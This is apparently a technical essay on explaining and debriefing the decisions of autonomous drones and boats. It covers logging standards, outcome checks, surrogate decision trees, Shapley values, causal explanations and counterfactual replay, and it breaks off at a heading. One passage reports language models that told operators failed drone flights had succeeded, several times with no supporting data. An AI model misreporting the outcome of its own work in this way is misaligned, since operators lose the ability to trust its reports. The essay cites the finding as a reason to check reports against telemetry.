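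IEEE 7001-2021 is a general standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. In *IEEE P7001*, Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) described the draft while they were working on it. The draft had five levels of transparency for accident investigators, each of which included the levels below it.

| Level | What investigators get |
|---|---|
| 1 | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during the accident |
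| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's outputs to its motors |
| 3 | The same log in an established standard format, with the robot's high-level decisions |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Tools from the designers for visualising the log |

A claim that a vehicle complies with the standard therefore means little unless it includes the level. Under the draft, a system could comply by reaching level 1 for just one of five groups, which included end users and the general public as well as investigators. In a worked example, the drafters considered level 3 enough for a hospital cleaning robot, partly because the robot would not learn. That suggests level 4 for a vehicle with a learned policy.

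Level 4 is difficult for that kind of vehicle because a neural network doesn't produce reasons that can be logged. A second program could add a reason such as "strong headwind" to the entry, but this would be an interpretation and might not reflect how the network reached its decision. The drafters debated whether a system should supply interpretations at all, since these could introduce errors or bias. It seems safer to log the numbers and work out the reasons in the review. If the log contains generated reasons, reviewers should treat them as hypotheses to test.

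Aviation guidance comes closest to what a debrief needs. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, which includes an objective for developers to provide a way to record and later retrieve the data needed for post-operation explanations of an AI system's behaviour. Recording should start automatically, no later than the system does, and continue for as long as the system operates. For routine safety monitoring, the data should be enough to detect departures from expected behaviour, establish when each one happened and how severe it was, and reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs during and, if possible, before it.

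EASA also wants the log to include the results of three checks made during operation: whether the inputs are within the conditions for which the developer guarantees performance, whether the outputs are within their expected limits, and whether the system's confidence is high enough. The first check could be especially useful in a debrief. If a drone turned back just after its inputs left the guaranteed range, the reviewer could start with that moment.

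Accident investigation requires more than routine monitoring does. The data should show when communication between the system and its user deteriorated, which may mean recording voices or images of the user's workstation. An aircraft also needs a memory unit that can survive a crash and hold data for long periods without power. Routine monitoring does not need crash protection, but both uses need software that converts the data into a readable form. An operator who needs the manufacturer's help to open the log may have to hold the debrief without the log.

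Issue 02 is non-binding guidance for AI that assists or works with a person. EASA (2026) has since released a proposed Issue 03 that extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to advanced automation, where the user may be remote or absent. Consultation on the proposal ran until 12 August 2026. EASA's first proposal for formal rules covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*.

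Neither EASA's recording objectives in Issue 02 nor the black box draft specifically mentions random seeds, the policy's memory or the scores of the alternatives. An organisation that wants to explain a learned policy's decisions should add these to its own requirements when it buys the vehicle.

### Establishing the outcome

Reviewers have to establish what the vehicle achieved before asking why it did something, or they may spend the debrief explaining a success that didn't happen.

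This is a real risk when the system that flew the mission also reports whether it succeeded. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) had language models command drones, most of them simulated, through software called DroneServer. Telemetry showed that 124 flights had failed, but the models had reported 62 of these as successes. The researchers read the transcripts of all 62 to find out why.

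In 5 cases, DroneServer had wrongly reported that the mission was complete, and the model repeated the error. In 23 cases, the server had sent a true message that was easy to misread. Usually the problem was the word "success", which meant the drone had accepted a command to move, but the model took it to mean the drone had arrived. In the other 34 cases, nothing from the server supported the model's claim.

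People can misread a status message in the same way. If the log has "success" next to a command to fly to waypoint 4, the reviewer should check the position data to see whether the drone got there. The 34 unsupported claims are a reason to check even when the status messages are reliable. A language model that commands a drone differs from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, but final reports from both need checking against telemetry.

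Looking only at the end of the telemetry can also mislead. A survey drone that photographs the whole site and one that turns back halfway may both finish on the same landing pad with their motors off. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 176 failures from simulated and real flights, in which the drone had completed its planned actions without achieving its task. A language model detected 23% of the failures when it judged the flights from their final state, and 90% when it used SRDrone's description of the whole flight. Human evaluators accepted 85% of the explanations based on the whole flight, compared with 15% of those based on the final state. When the task was to fly through a square frame, judging from the final state also led the model to class some correct flights as failures.

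Most of this improvement came from how SRDrone presented the data. When the researchers gave the model the recorded sequence without first converting it into statements such as "the drone moved forward 1 metre", it detected only 31% of the failures. People read tracks on a map much better than columns of coordinates, so a debrief should plot the data before anyone judges the outcome. The drones in this study followed plans written by a language model, so the percentages may not apply to learned policies, but the problem with final states should, since it depends on the task and not on what controls the drone.

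The operator can make the judgement easier by writing down the conditions for success before launch. For the survey drone, these might be a photograph of every part of the site, a GPS position for each photograph, and an undamaged landing. The reviewer then marks each condition as met, not met or unknown. "Unknown" is the right answer when there is a gap in the log, even if the rest of the mission went well.

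### Choosing the moments

Once the outcome is clear, the reviewers have to pick which decisions to discuss. Spending one minute on each of the 1,350 decisions in the 22.5-minute mission would take 22.5 hours.

Research on summarising policies offers one way to choose. HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that Saulières describes, ranks states by importance and shows a short sequence around each of the top ones, so that the viewer can see what led up to it and what followed. A common measure of importance is the difference between the highest and lowest action-values in a state:

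$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

The score is high when, by the policy's estimates, a wrong choice would lead to a much worse outcome, and close to zero when the choice hardly matters. The table applies the score to the invented survey drone, which gets 10 for returning with photographs, 1 for returning without them and −100 for a crash. At minute 12, "continue" means turning round again to resume the survey.

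| Moment | Chance of success if it continues | Q(continue) | Q(turn back) | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 3: light wind, drone continues | 95% | 4.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Minute 11: wind rising, drone turns back | 91.5% | 0.65 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Minute 12: strong wind, drone flying home | 85% | −6.5 | 1 | 7.5 |

Minute 12 gets the highest score because resuming the survey in a strong wind would have been a serious mistake. The turnaround gets the lowest, even though it is the decision the operator wants explained. This will happen whenever conditions worsen gradually, because the policy changes its choice where the two values cross, and the difference between them there is almost zero. A reviewer who relied on importance alone could miss the decision that ended the mission.

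The score is also sensitive to bad options that the policy would never choose. Suppose the drone is over a lake and can also land immediately, which would destroy it and is worth −100. The importance of minute 3 rises to 104.5, while minutes 11 and 12 both score 101, so the ranking now depends almost entirely on the option to land. Subtracting the second-highest value instead of the lowest fixes this and restores the scores in the table.

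Conditions change little from one second to the next, so the five highest-scoring moments may all come from the same gust of wind. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV selects more varied sequences. Five 20-second sequences would take 100 seconds to watch, which leaves plenty of time for discussion.

HIGHLIGHTS summarises how a policy behaves in general, which is slightly different from explaining one mission. Other methods look for "critical states", but Saulières found that the definition varied across the eight papers on them. The definitions share the idea of a state that strongly affects the policy's behaviour. Some of these methods also use action-values, which not every policy produces. When developers have retrained a vehicle's policy, a more useful method may be to compare the old and new policies and pick out the states where their expected performance differs most. An operator could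 use these states to see where experience with the old version no longer applies.

Selecting by events is simpler and catches the turnaround directly. The reviewer marks every moment when the vehicle changed its goal or course, lost its radio link, triggered an alarm or received a command. This needs no action-values, so it works for any policy. Like event logging, though, it misses moments when the vehicle should have reacted and did not.

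Selecting by surprise means looking for moments when things turned out differently from what the policy's values implied. One measure is the correction term from Q-learning, which compares the value of the chosen action with what followed:

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

Suppose the survey drone is in a light wind, where continuing is worth 4.5, and a strong gust arrives before its next decision. The best option is now to turn back, which is worth 1. With no reward in between and $\gamma$ set to 1, the surprise is 1 − 4.5 = −3.5. A large negative surprise marks a moment when the mission's prospects suddenly got worse. If the wind had risen slowly, each step would have produced only a small surprise, so this measure can also miss a gradual turnaround.

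The operator's questions should take priority over these scores. An operator who noticed the drone pause near a building will want to discuss that moment, whatever its score. A button on the control station for marking moments during the mission helps, because operators may not remember the exact time afterwards. Operators of underwater vehicles usually have to choose moments from the recovered track instead.

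A more serious flaw is that importance and surprise both depend on the policy's own estimates. Suppose that at minute 5 the drone narrowly misses a power line. Its state has no feature for obstacles, so the power line doesn't affect the policy's estimates. Continuing still scores 4.5 and turning back 1, which gives an importance of 3.5, the same as for any other moment in a light wind. If the real chance of getting past the line is 50%, continuing is worth −45 and the importance should be 46. The estimates don't change as the drone passes the line, so the surprise is zero.

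A policy that does receive camera images can have the same problem if its training never included power lines. A low score means only that the policy's estimates gave no sign of danger, so these scores may be least likely to reveal the mistakes that an operator most needs to hear about.

Reviewers need at least one way to choose moments that does not depend on the policy. If the drone carries a laser scanner, software can list the moments when the drone came closest to an obstacle, even if the policy never used the scanner. The log therefore has to include data from sensors the policy did not use. Someone should also watch the whole video, which takes less than six minutes at four times normal speed for this mission. A thin cable may be hard to spot at that speed, so it helps to slow the video wherever the drone flew low or close to structures.

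## Approximating the policy with a readable model

Once the reviewers have chosen a decision to discuss, they need to explain it. If a neural network made the decision, an engineer can fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, that imitates the network's choices, and read a reason from the surrogate. The surrogate is usually a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. Saulières found 34 works that build surrogates of learned policies, and half of them use trees.

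### From a log to a reason

The engineer first collects pairs of a state and the action the policy chose in it. Suppose simulated flights of the survey drone produce 1,000 pairs, and the drone turned back in 100 of them. A fitting program tries every feature and threshold and keeps the question that best separates the turnarounds from the other decisions, which might be whether the battery voltage was below 14.4 volts. The drone turned back in 90 of the 120 cases below that voltage and in only 10 of the 880 above it. The program then repeats the search within each group. It might find that the other 10 turnarounds all happened in headwinds above 12 metres per second. It stops when each group contains mostly one action or the tree reaches a size limit.

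The engineer explains a decision by answering the tree's questions from the log. If the voltage was 14.1 volts, the answer to the first question leads to "turn back", and the reason is low voltage. *Towards Explaining Autonomy with Verbalised Decision Tree States* describes software that stores such a result as a behaviour (for example, obstacle avoidance), a cause (obstacle found) and a time. A language generator then turns the entry into a sentence.

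The tree can agree with the policy on every logged decision and still give the wrong reason. Suppose every cold morning in the logged flights was also windy. A question about wind would then separate the turnarounds about as well as a question about voltage, and the program might pick wind. The operators would hear that the headwind caused the turnaround, which is the same mistake they made in the cold-battery debrief. The engineer needs some cases with one condition but not the other, such as a cold, still morning.

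The simplest source of state-action pairs for fitting the tree is the policy's own flights, but these may contain few emergencies. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (Al-Tamari and Kadour, 2026) added random disturbances to a simulated controller's actions to record how it recovered. Another method lets the tree control the simulated vehicle, records what the policy would have done in each state the tree reaches, and refits the tree with the new pairs. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses this method. It matters most if the tree has to control a vehicle, because the tree's small mistakes can lead it into states that the policy never visited.

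In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) also tested a variant that weights each state by how much the worst possible action would hurt performance. This is essentially the importance score used to choose moments for review, so a gradual turnaround gets very little weight. The weighting makes sense for a tree that has to fly well, since mistakes matter little when the available actions lead to similar results. But in a debrief, it means the tree has been trained least to imitate the decision the operator is asking about.

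### Shapley values

A path through a tree lists the conditions a decision met, but not how much each one mattered. Shapley values, which come from game theory, measure each input's contribution. Each value is that input's share of the difference between the model's output for this decision and its average output.

Suppose a model of the survey drone gives a 10% chance of turning back on average. If the engineer fills in only the low voltage, the chance is 60%. With only the strong headwind it is 20%, and with both it is 90%. The contribution of the voltage depends on which input comes first: it adds 50 percentage points if it comes before the wind and 70 if it comes after. The Shapley value is the average over the two orders:

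$$\phi_{\text{voltage}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(60-10)+(90-20)\right] = 60$$

$$\phi_{\text{wind}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(20-10)+(90-60)\right] = 20$$

The two values add up to 80, the gap between the average and this decision. Five inputs have 120 possible orders, and with many more inputs the software has to estimate the average from a sample of orders.

The operator now knows that voltage contributed three times as much as wind, but not the voltage at which the drone would have continued, which is more useful for planning. Another problem is that the software usually leaves an input out by substituting values from other flights, which can create combinations that never occur, such as a freezing battery on a hot afternoon. The model's output for these may mean very little. Finally, Shapley values computed on a surrogate describe the surrogate, not the policy. Engineers can compute them on the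 policy itself if they can run it.

### A trial with uncrewed boats

*A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour* (Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial of the surrogate method on real vehicles. The researchers worked with SeeByte, whose software drives uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles. In their missions, a boat called Heron carried out the objectives while another, Philos, looked for obstacles and sent Heron warnings.

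The researchers ran ten simulated missions of about 22.5 minutes each and collected 5,056 instances, each pairing the boat's behaviour with five features: whether a plan was ready, the current objective, the type of progress, whether the objective had changed, and whether there was an obstacle. The six possible behaviours were waiting, transit, surveying, holding position, replanned transit and avoiding an obstacle. A decision tree with at most 15 endpoints predicted the behaviour correctly in 89.8% of instances.

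A neural network trained on the same data got 89.9%, so the tree's simplicity was probably not the problem. The boats' autonomy was deterministic (the same internal state always led to the same behaviour), so both models should have come much closer to 100% if the five features had included everything the software used. Gavriilidis and colleagues also suspected that an internal variable was missing.

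They report one false explanation in detail. A boat had already started its survey, but the progress feature did not show this, so the tree predicted the wrong behaviour and the software explained a decision the boat had not made. A bigger tree would not have helped, because the same five feature values can occur with different behaviours. Someone has to find the missing variable and log it. With a learned policy, that variable could easily be the network's internal memory.

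The tree's path and the Shapley values explained this error differently. The path used progress, the current objective and whether the objective had changed, while the Shapley values attributed the error only to the current objective. Neither could identify the actual cause, because neither method can attribute an error to a variable missing from its inputs.

A debrief has an advantage here because the log records what the boat did. If the tree predicts something else, the reviewers should throw out its explanation. This check takes little effort and would have caught the false explanation, but it can't detect when the tree predicts the right action for the wrong reason.

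In a trial on the Charles River in Boston, agreement rose to 99% on 1,331 instances. This doesn't show that the surrogate works better on the water, because the trial left out holding position, which the tree had often confused with other behaviours in simulation. The few remaining errors were between surveying and transit, and the researchers again attributed them to a missing variable.

The vehicles were real, but their policy was not learned. The explanations were evaluated only informally, and Gavriilidis and colleagues left a formal user study for later.

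### Agreement on rare decisions

Overall agreement can also be high because the vehicle does the same thing most of the time. Suppose the survey drone turned back in 100 of 10,000 logged decisions, or 1%. The table compares two surrogates.

| | Never predicts turning back | Predicts turning back at low voltage |
|---|---|---|
| Turnarounds predicted correctly | 0 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Other decisions predicted correctly | 9,900 of 9,900 | 9,750 of 9,900 |
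| Overall agreement | 99% | 98.4% |

An engineer who chose between the two surrogates on overall agreement would pick the first, even though it cannot explain any of the turnarounds.

The remedy is to measure agreement on the kind of decision under review. For turnarounds, this means measuring both the share of real turnarounds the surrogate predicted and the share of its predicted turnarounds that happened. The second surrogate predicted 90% of the real turnarounds, but only 90 of the 240 it predicted happened. Its voltage rule is too broad and is probably missing a condition, so "it turned back because the voltage was low" would mislead an operator who wants to know when the drone will turn back next.

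One mission may contain only one turnaround, too few to calculate a rate of agreement between the surrogate and the policy. The engineer can instead create several hundred situations close to the logged one, for example by slightly varying the voltage and wind, and check how often the two choose the same action. The engineer could also use these situations to test the policy directly, without a surrogate, but a tree that passes the check summarises the policy's choices in a few rules.

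### Learned policies as trees and programs

Developers sometimes fit a simple model to a network and then use it in the network's place, which they call distillation. If the vehicle itself ran on the tree, the tree's path would be the actual reason for each decision, and nobody would have to check whether the tree agreed with the network. It is unclear how much performance the vehicle would lose.

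Kohler and colleagues distilled networks into roughly 40,000 smaller policies, including trees and weighted sums. The smaller policies almost always matched the networks on simple control tasks. On simulated robots and Atari games, they did worse than the networks on average, even with the best imitation method. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for trees with up to 1,024 endpoints. Most trees performed about as well as their networks, and one did much better on a simulated lunar lander. But the trees for two simulated running and walking robots earned much less reward than their networks.

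A simple form also doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. To compare policies fairly, Kohler and colleagues rewrote them as plain programs. One program drives a simulated car up a hill by calculating three weighted sums and choosing the action with the largest sum. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but an operator would learn little from a coefficient of −30.830.

In Al-Tamari and Kadour's tests, the tree and the network both balanced a pole on a simulated cart for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 runs. These scores alone would not show that the network made small, smooth corrections, whereas the tree switched rapidly between pushing one way and the other. An explanation taken from this tree would therefore describe a different style of control from the network's. Trees that end in a formula instead of a fixed action may suit steering and thrust better. *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning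 docking agent using linear model trees* (2022) applied that type of tree to a learned docking policy.

The work closest to mission decisions is *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, by Farooq and Iqbal (2026). In their main test, five simulated drones moved around a 20-by-20 grid, exchanged messages and tried to capture three targets. The researchers fitted decision trees to each drone's learned policy, varying the maximum number of questions in a path.

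| Most questions in a path | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|
| 10 | 91.2% |
| 12 | 95.4% |
| 15 | 97.9% |
| 20 | 98.3% |

With 15 questions per path, each tree had about 1,800 questions in total. Nobody will read a whole tree in a debrief, but a reviewer could follow one path. Farooq and Iqbal suggest extracting only the parts that lead to dangerous outcomes, which have 8 to 15 questions. The high agreement also depended on features they designed by hand, such as the distance to the nearest target. With only the drones' raw observations, agreement dropped to 78.2%.

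At 97.9% agreement, the trees and the networks still chose differently about four times per drone over a 200-step mission. About 68% of these disagreements occurred when a drone had at least three others within communication range, and only 7% when it was close to a collision. A formal model built from the trees therefore estimated the collision risk well, but it put the chance of capturing all three targets at 43.8%, compared with 48.2% for the networks in simulation. These trees would be better at explaining how a drone avoided a collision than why a crowded group failed to finish its search.

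### "Because" and "in order to"

A path through a tree gives the conditions for an action, but operators may also want to know what the action was meant to achieve. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, answered such questions with a causal graph. Its arrows show which variables affect which others, and each arrow is labelled with the action that produces the effect. For the survey drone, an arrow labelled "turn back" might link the distance to home with the charge left on landing, and another might link that charge with a safe return, which earns a reward. By following the arrows, an operator can see that the drone turned back to land with enough charge.

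The researchers drew the arrows by hand, and software estimated the strength of each effect from recorded experience. They tested the method on an agent playing a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game. If someone asked why the agent hadn't built barracks, the explanation would be that it was better to build supply depots, since the goal was to destroy more enemy units and buildings. In a study with 120 people, these explanations helped participants predict the agent's next action better than the baseline did, but had no significant effect on trust.

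*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out a serious flaw in this approach. The equations describe the game, not the agent's policy, so they can show that an action made sense, but not what led the agent to take it. If a drone turned back because of a faulty sensor, this method could still give a sensible justification for turning back.

The 2020 system therefore took the reason for an action from a surrogate tree and the goal from the graph. It also predicted which later action the current one would make possible. For example, an explanation might be that the agent trained soldiers because it had fewer than 18 units, to enable an attack, with the goal of destroying the enemy. The idea of including the later action came from 240 explanations written by 30 people, who often referred to what the agent would do next.

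Ninety crowd workers then tried the explanations in three StarCraft II scenarios. In one, an aircraft had to find a missing unit and bring it home. Participants predicted the agent's next action correctly 80% of the time with the new explanations, 71% with the earlier causal ones and 62% with none. The difference between the two types of explanation could be due to chance. It was clear only in a scenario where participants had to choose their own actions to help the agent, with 81% correct using the new explanations and 50% using the earlier ones. The surrogate tree agreed with the agent on 97% of actions in StarCraft II but on only 68% for a simulated two-legged walker, so the reasons it gave for the walker's actions would often have been wrong.

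Combining the tree with the graph creates another risk, because the system drops any condition in the tree's path that the graph does not connect to the action. This makes answers shorter and more sensible. But suppose a drone's policy has learned, by some accident of training, to turn back when the sun is low. The hand-drawn graph would have no arrow for this, so the system would delete the condition the operator most needed to know about. In a debrief, reviewers should see the full path as well. They should also treat "in order to" as a statement about results that training rewarded, since the policy contains no record of a purpose.

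Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, removed the need to draw the arrows by hand. Their software estimates from recorded play whether a change in one variable changes another, after controlling for the other variables. The resulting model predicted 86.0% of actions in a small strategy game, compared with 80.3% for a tree, although a tree did better on a simple pole-balancing task. They present the graph as a surrogate for the policy's behaviour, not an account of the network's internal reasoning. The method assumes that the data include every relevant variable, an assumption that failed on the boats. In a study of eight experienced players, predictions were right in 8 of 8 cases with the graphs and 4 of 8 without them. The result is encouraging, but the study is far too small to be conclusive.

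### CAMEL

CAMEL, one of the projects in DARPA's explainable AI programme, is the closest that causal explanations have come to an after-action review. Charles River Analytics' *From Tools to Trusted Teammates* motivates it with the example of a small-unit leader who must decide whether to rely on an unmanned ground vehicle for supplies and reconnaissance, but the team tested CAMEL on images of pedestrians and on StarCraft II.

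In the StarCraft II work described in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021), a player defended a base with two groups of soldiers and could hand one group over to a learned agent. The agents were too complex to explain during play, so the team built an after-action review. The player watched a replay and could pick any of the agent's actions from a timeline to see which factors had led to it. A separate causal model supplied these factors in terms a player would use, such as the number of enemies in the top half of the map.

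The team had deliberately given the agent faults. In one example, it stopped attacking if there was an enemy in the bottom-left quarter of the map and an odd number of friendly soldiers. After the explanations, players were better at judging when to use the agent and scored higher. Some lured enemies out of the quarter that triggered the fault. A debrief should likewise change how people use the agent as well as how they feel about it. The faults were clearly defined rules, though, and a network's own faults may be much harder to express. The players also had a guided tutorial, and some still rejected correct explanations because no human would fail that way.

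Druce and colleagues had trouble deciding which factors to report. They give the example of flowers that died but would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen of England had watered them. Only the gardener's failure to water them is a useful explanation. Similarly, the survey drone might have continued if its battery had been warmer or its target closer. If the site is fixed, the operator can do something only about the battery.

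The method failed on an earlier CAMEL agent, which played the Atari game Amidar well and seemed to dodge enemies on purpose. The team could not get sensible explanations for its moves. When they eventually removed enemies, moved the player or marked parts of the board as already visited, the agent's score collapsed. It had memorised good moves for familiar situations, with no general rule for choosing them. A tree fitted to its normal games might well have produced neat rules about avoiding enemies, but the agent had no such rules, which the team discovered only by running it in changed situations.

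## Replaying a decision and reading the policy's own predictions

Counterfactual replay tests a single recorded decision. An engineer puts the policy back in the situation from the log, changes one thing and checks whether the result changes. Johnson's Debrief did much the same with a hand-written pilot program, and the same kind of test exposed CAMEL's Amidar agent. Because replay uses the policy that controlled the vehicle, engineers don't need to check whether a surrogate agrees with it.

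Reading the log closely can't replace this test. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), which is about software agents, argues that someone who reads a finished record can't tell a cause of the failure from something that merely happened alongside it. Some methods for such agents define the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have changed the outcome, but they ask a language model to guess that step from the transcript instead of correcting it and rerunning the agent.

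### The procedure

A replay has five steps:

1. Restore the recorded situation, including the policy's inputs, its internal memory and the software version.
2. Run the policy with nothing changed, and check that it chooses the logged action.
3. Change one input, or force the policy to take a different action.
4. Run the policy again. To find out how the mission would have ended, connect the policy to a simulator and run both forward many times, with different gusts and sensor noise.
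5. Compare the results with those of the unchanged runs.

Step 2 checks the log for gaps, because their effects could be mistaken for the effect of the change. Gaps are a risk with ordinary drones. Kim, Kim and colleagues write in *From Control Model to Program* that these drones' flight logs record only high-level control states and events, not how the control program ran.

*ReplayRCA* (2026) uses a similar procedure to score diagnoses of software agents that failed a task. The reviewer names one step and a replacement action. The test resets the environment to its exact state before that step, carries out the replacement, and lets the agent continue alone. The diagnosis's score is the fraction of repeated runs in which the agent succeeds. The same test could check an operator's claim that the drone should have gone round the building, but only in a simulator, because nobody can recreate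 the exact air conditions of a real flight.

### Why the vehicle chose, and whether it chose well

Changing an input and changing an action answer different questions. The choice effect of an input is the change in the probability of the chosen action when the engineer alters that input:

$$E_{\text{choice}} = \pi(a \mid s) - \pi(a \mid s')$$

Here $a$ is the action the vehicle took, $s$ is the recorded state, and $s'$ is the same state with one input altered. If raising the voltage reading cuts the probability of turning back from 0.9 to 0.2, the effect is 0.7, and the low reading was a reason for the turnaround. A policy that always picks the same action in a given state can only produce an effect of 0 or 1, so the engineer can raise the voltage reading in small steps to find where the chosen action changes.

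The outcome effect is the change in the result when the engineer alters the action:

$$E_{\text{outcome}} = \bar{G}(s,a) - \bar{G}(s,a')$$

$\bar{G}$ is the average result over many simulated runs, such as total reward or the share of missions that succeeded, and $a'$ is the alternative action. A positive effect means the vehicle's choice was better than the alternative.

The operator can use the choice effect to learn why the vehicle chose as it did, because only the information reaching the policy has changed, but not to judge whether the choice was sensible. The outcome effect shows whether the vehicle chose well. It would be the same if the vehicle had picked the action at random, so it can't explain why the vehicle picked it.

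Suppose a faulty sensor reported a low voltage when the battery was nearly full. The choice effect would show that the reading caused the turnaround. The outcome effect would show that continuing was better, if the simulator started with the battery's true charge rather than the false reading. Together, these results are a reason to repair the sensor before retraining the policy. A good decision made for a bad reason is more dangerous, because an operator who saw only the good outcome would trust the policy more. For example, a policy that turns back because the sun is low may do so on a day when the wind would have brought the drone down.

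*Fighter Jet Navigation and Combat using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Explainable AI* (2025) reports outcomes of this kind for a learned policy in a simulated aircraft. It compares the average reward over 1,000 episodes for the action the policy chose and for each alternative. When the policy chose to shoot, shooting earned a higher average reward than the other actions. This is evidence that the policy generally shoots at the right times, but operators in a debrief need the comparison for one recorded situation.

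The number of runs also matters. If 90 of 100 simulated missions succeed, the margin of error on the success rate is about 6 percentage points either way, so a 3-point difference between two actions could easily be chance. Estimating the risk of rare disasters takes even more runs. An action that causes a crash 1% of the time has a 37% chance of causing none in 100 runs. Simulating both actions with the same set of gusts makes the comparison depend less on luck.

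### Judging the decision without hindsight

"Would it have been better to continue?" can mean either whether turning back was a good decision given the information available to the drone, or whether the mission would have succeeded that day. The simulator should cover the range of weather that was likely given that information to answer the first question, and use the weather that actually followed to answer the second. If the wind unexpectedly dropped a minute after the drone turned back, the decision may have been right even though continuing would have worked. An operator deciding whether to trust the policy mostly needs the answer to the first question.

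Software can easily present a prediction of what might have happened as an account of what would have happened. In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested two driving world models, which are neural networks that generate video of what a car's camera would see after a given action. Developers often present such models as showing what would have happened if the car had acted differently. The usual method gives the model the alternative action and the video up to the decision, but not the recording of what came next. If another car then pulled out of a side street, the model has no information about it.

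The researchers built 186 cases in a driving simulator, where they could rerun a scene with a different action and record the true alternative. They scored each generated video from 0 (matching a scene in which the event never happened) to 1 (matching the true alternative). The two models scored 0.38 and 0.31, so their videos looked more like scenes without the event. When the researchers transferred what the camera had later recorded into the new viewpoint and used the models only to fill in the rest, the scores rose to 0.70 and 0.67.

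For a drone, the equivalent is to feed the wind recorded after the decision into the simulator. This works best over short periods. Zhang and colleagues' videos covered one second, and the other vehicles followed fixed scripts whatever the car did.

### Showing people the alternative

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, tested whether seeing the outcome of an alternative action helps people understand a policy. Their software, COViz, forces a simulated car on a motorway to take its second-best action and then lets the policy drive for another seven steps. A video shows this car moving apart from the one that took the policy's first choice.

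The researchers trained three policies with different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants recruited online watched four situations per policy and judged which of two aims carried more weight in the policy. Some saw the COViz videos, some saw bars that split the policy's expected reward by type (reward decomposition), and others saw both. The table gives the share of correct answers.

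| Explanation | First study (115 people) | Second study (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Clips of normal driving only | 31% | Not included |
| COViz videos | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Videos and bars together | 64% | 63% |

In the second study, everyone saw the combination last, so practice may have helped. The first study avoided this problem by showing each person only one type of explanation, and its result was almost the same, so the combination seems to have been a real improvement. The videos and bars were less impressive separately, given that if participants were choosing between just two aims, as the sample question suggests, guessing would have been right half the time.

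Most participants in the second study did not prefer what helped them most. Of the 49 participants, 28 ranked the videos first and 26 ranked the combination last.

The policy can often undo the single action that COViz forces, which would be a problem in a debrief. When the researchers selected situations by the gap between action-values, the car returned to its original path so quickly that the two versions looked nearly identical. A drone forced to continue for one second might likewise turn back in the next. The engineer should force the alternative for as long as the operator has in mind, for example until the drone reaches the site. The engineer should also choose the alternative based on the operator's question, since the policy's second-best action may not be the one the operator expected.

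### What would have changed the vehicle's mind

Forcing an action shows its consequences, but not what would have made the vehicle choose it. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) adds a reverse model to DreamerV3, a system that learns a world model during training and uses it to train its policy. The reverse model is trained on the same experience in reverse order, so it predicts the previous situation from the next one and the action between them. When a user names the action they wanted, the world model predicts where it would lead, and the reverse model works back from there to produce an image of a situation in which the policy should have chosen that action.

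The researchers tested these images on 70 people recruited online, who watched a simulated robot fail to make coffee in a game-like kitchen. In each of four scenarios, an object had been removed, moved or blocked. The recipes used ingredients such as lava so that participants couldn't guess the cause of the failure from common sense. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 people also saw a generated image beside each snapshot. Participants then chose an object and what had happened to it from lists that allowed 16 combinations.

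People who saw the generated images found the cause 65% of the time, compared with 27% for people who didn't, and took no longer. The benefit varied by scenario. When the researchers moved an essential object, 86% found the cause with the images and 33% without. When they removed an object that the recipe didn't need, only 27% found the cause with the images and 3% without.

This is a large effect, but the test suited the method. The researchers trained each robot in one fixed layout so that it would fail when something changed. The generated images therefore probably looked much like that layout, which makes the task close to spotting the difference between two pictures. A drone trained in thousands of conditions has no single layout to compare against. The reverse model also learned from the same experience as the policy, so it may be unreliable in situations unlike its training.

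In a debrief, reviewers should treat a generated image as a hypothesis about the policy. The engineer can test it by giving the policy the generated situation and checking whether it chooses the desired action. If it does, the operator may learn, for example, that the drone would have landed if the pad had been clear of snow.

### A proposal for human-robot teams

Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, include counterfactual analysis in a post-mission debrief. They address trust within teams of people and robots, for example in search and rescue. During the mission, software would estimate how far team members trusted each other and prompt actions to keep that trust sufficient, such as a robot apologising, explaining itself, or handing control to a person so that the task required less trust in the robot. Afterwards, the team would use logs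 of actions, surroundings and trust estimates to simulate other courses of action and assess whether a different response would have worked better. A plan written before the mission, setting out who controls what and when, would help the team tell a technical fault from a person acting outside their role.

Webb and Hunt propose this but do not report a test of it. It would be harder to carry out than replaying a drone's decision. Engineers can re-run a drone's stored policy, but the simulator would have to predict how people, such as firefighters, would have responded to an apology or a change of control.

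### Agents that plan ahead

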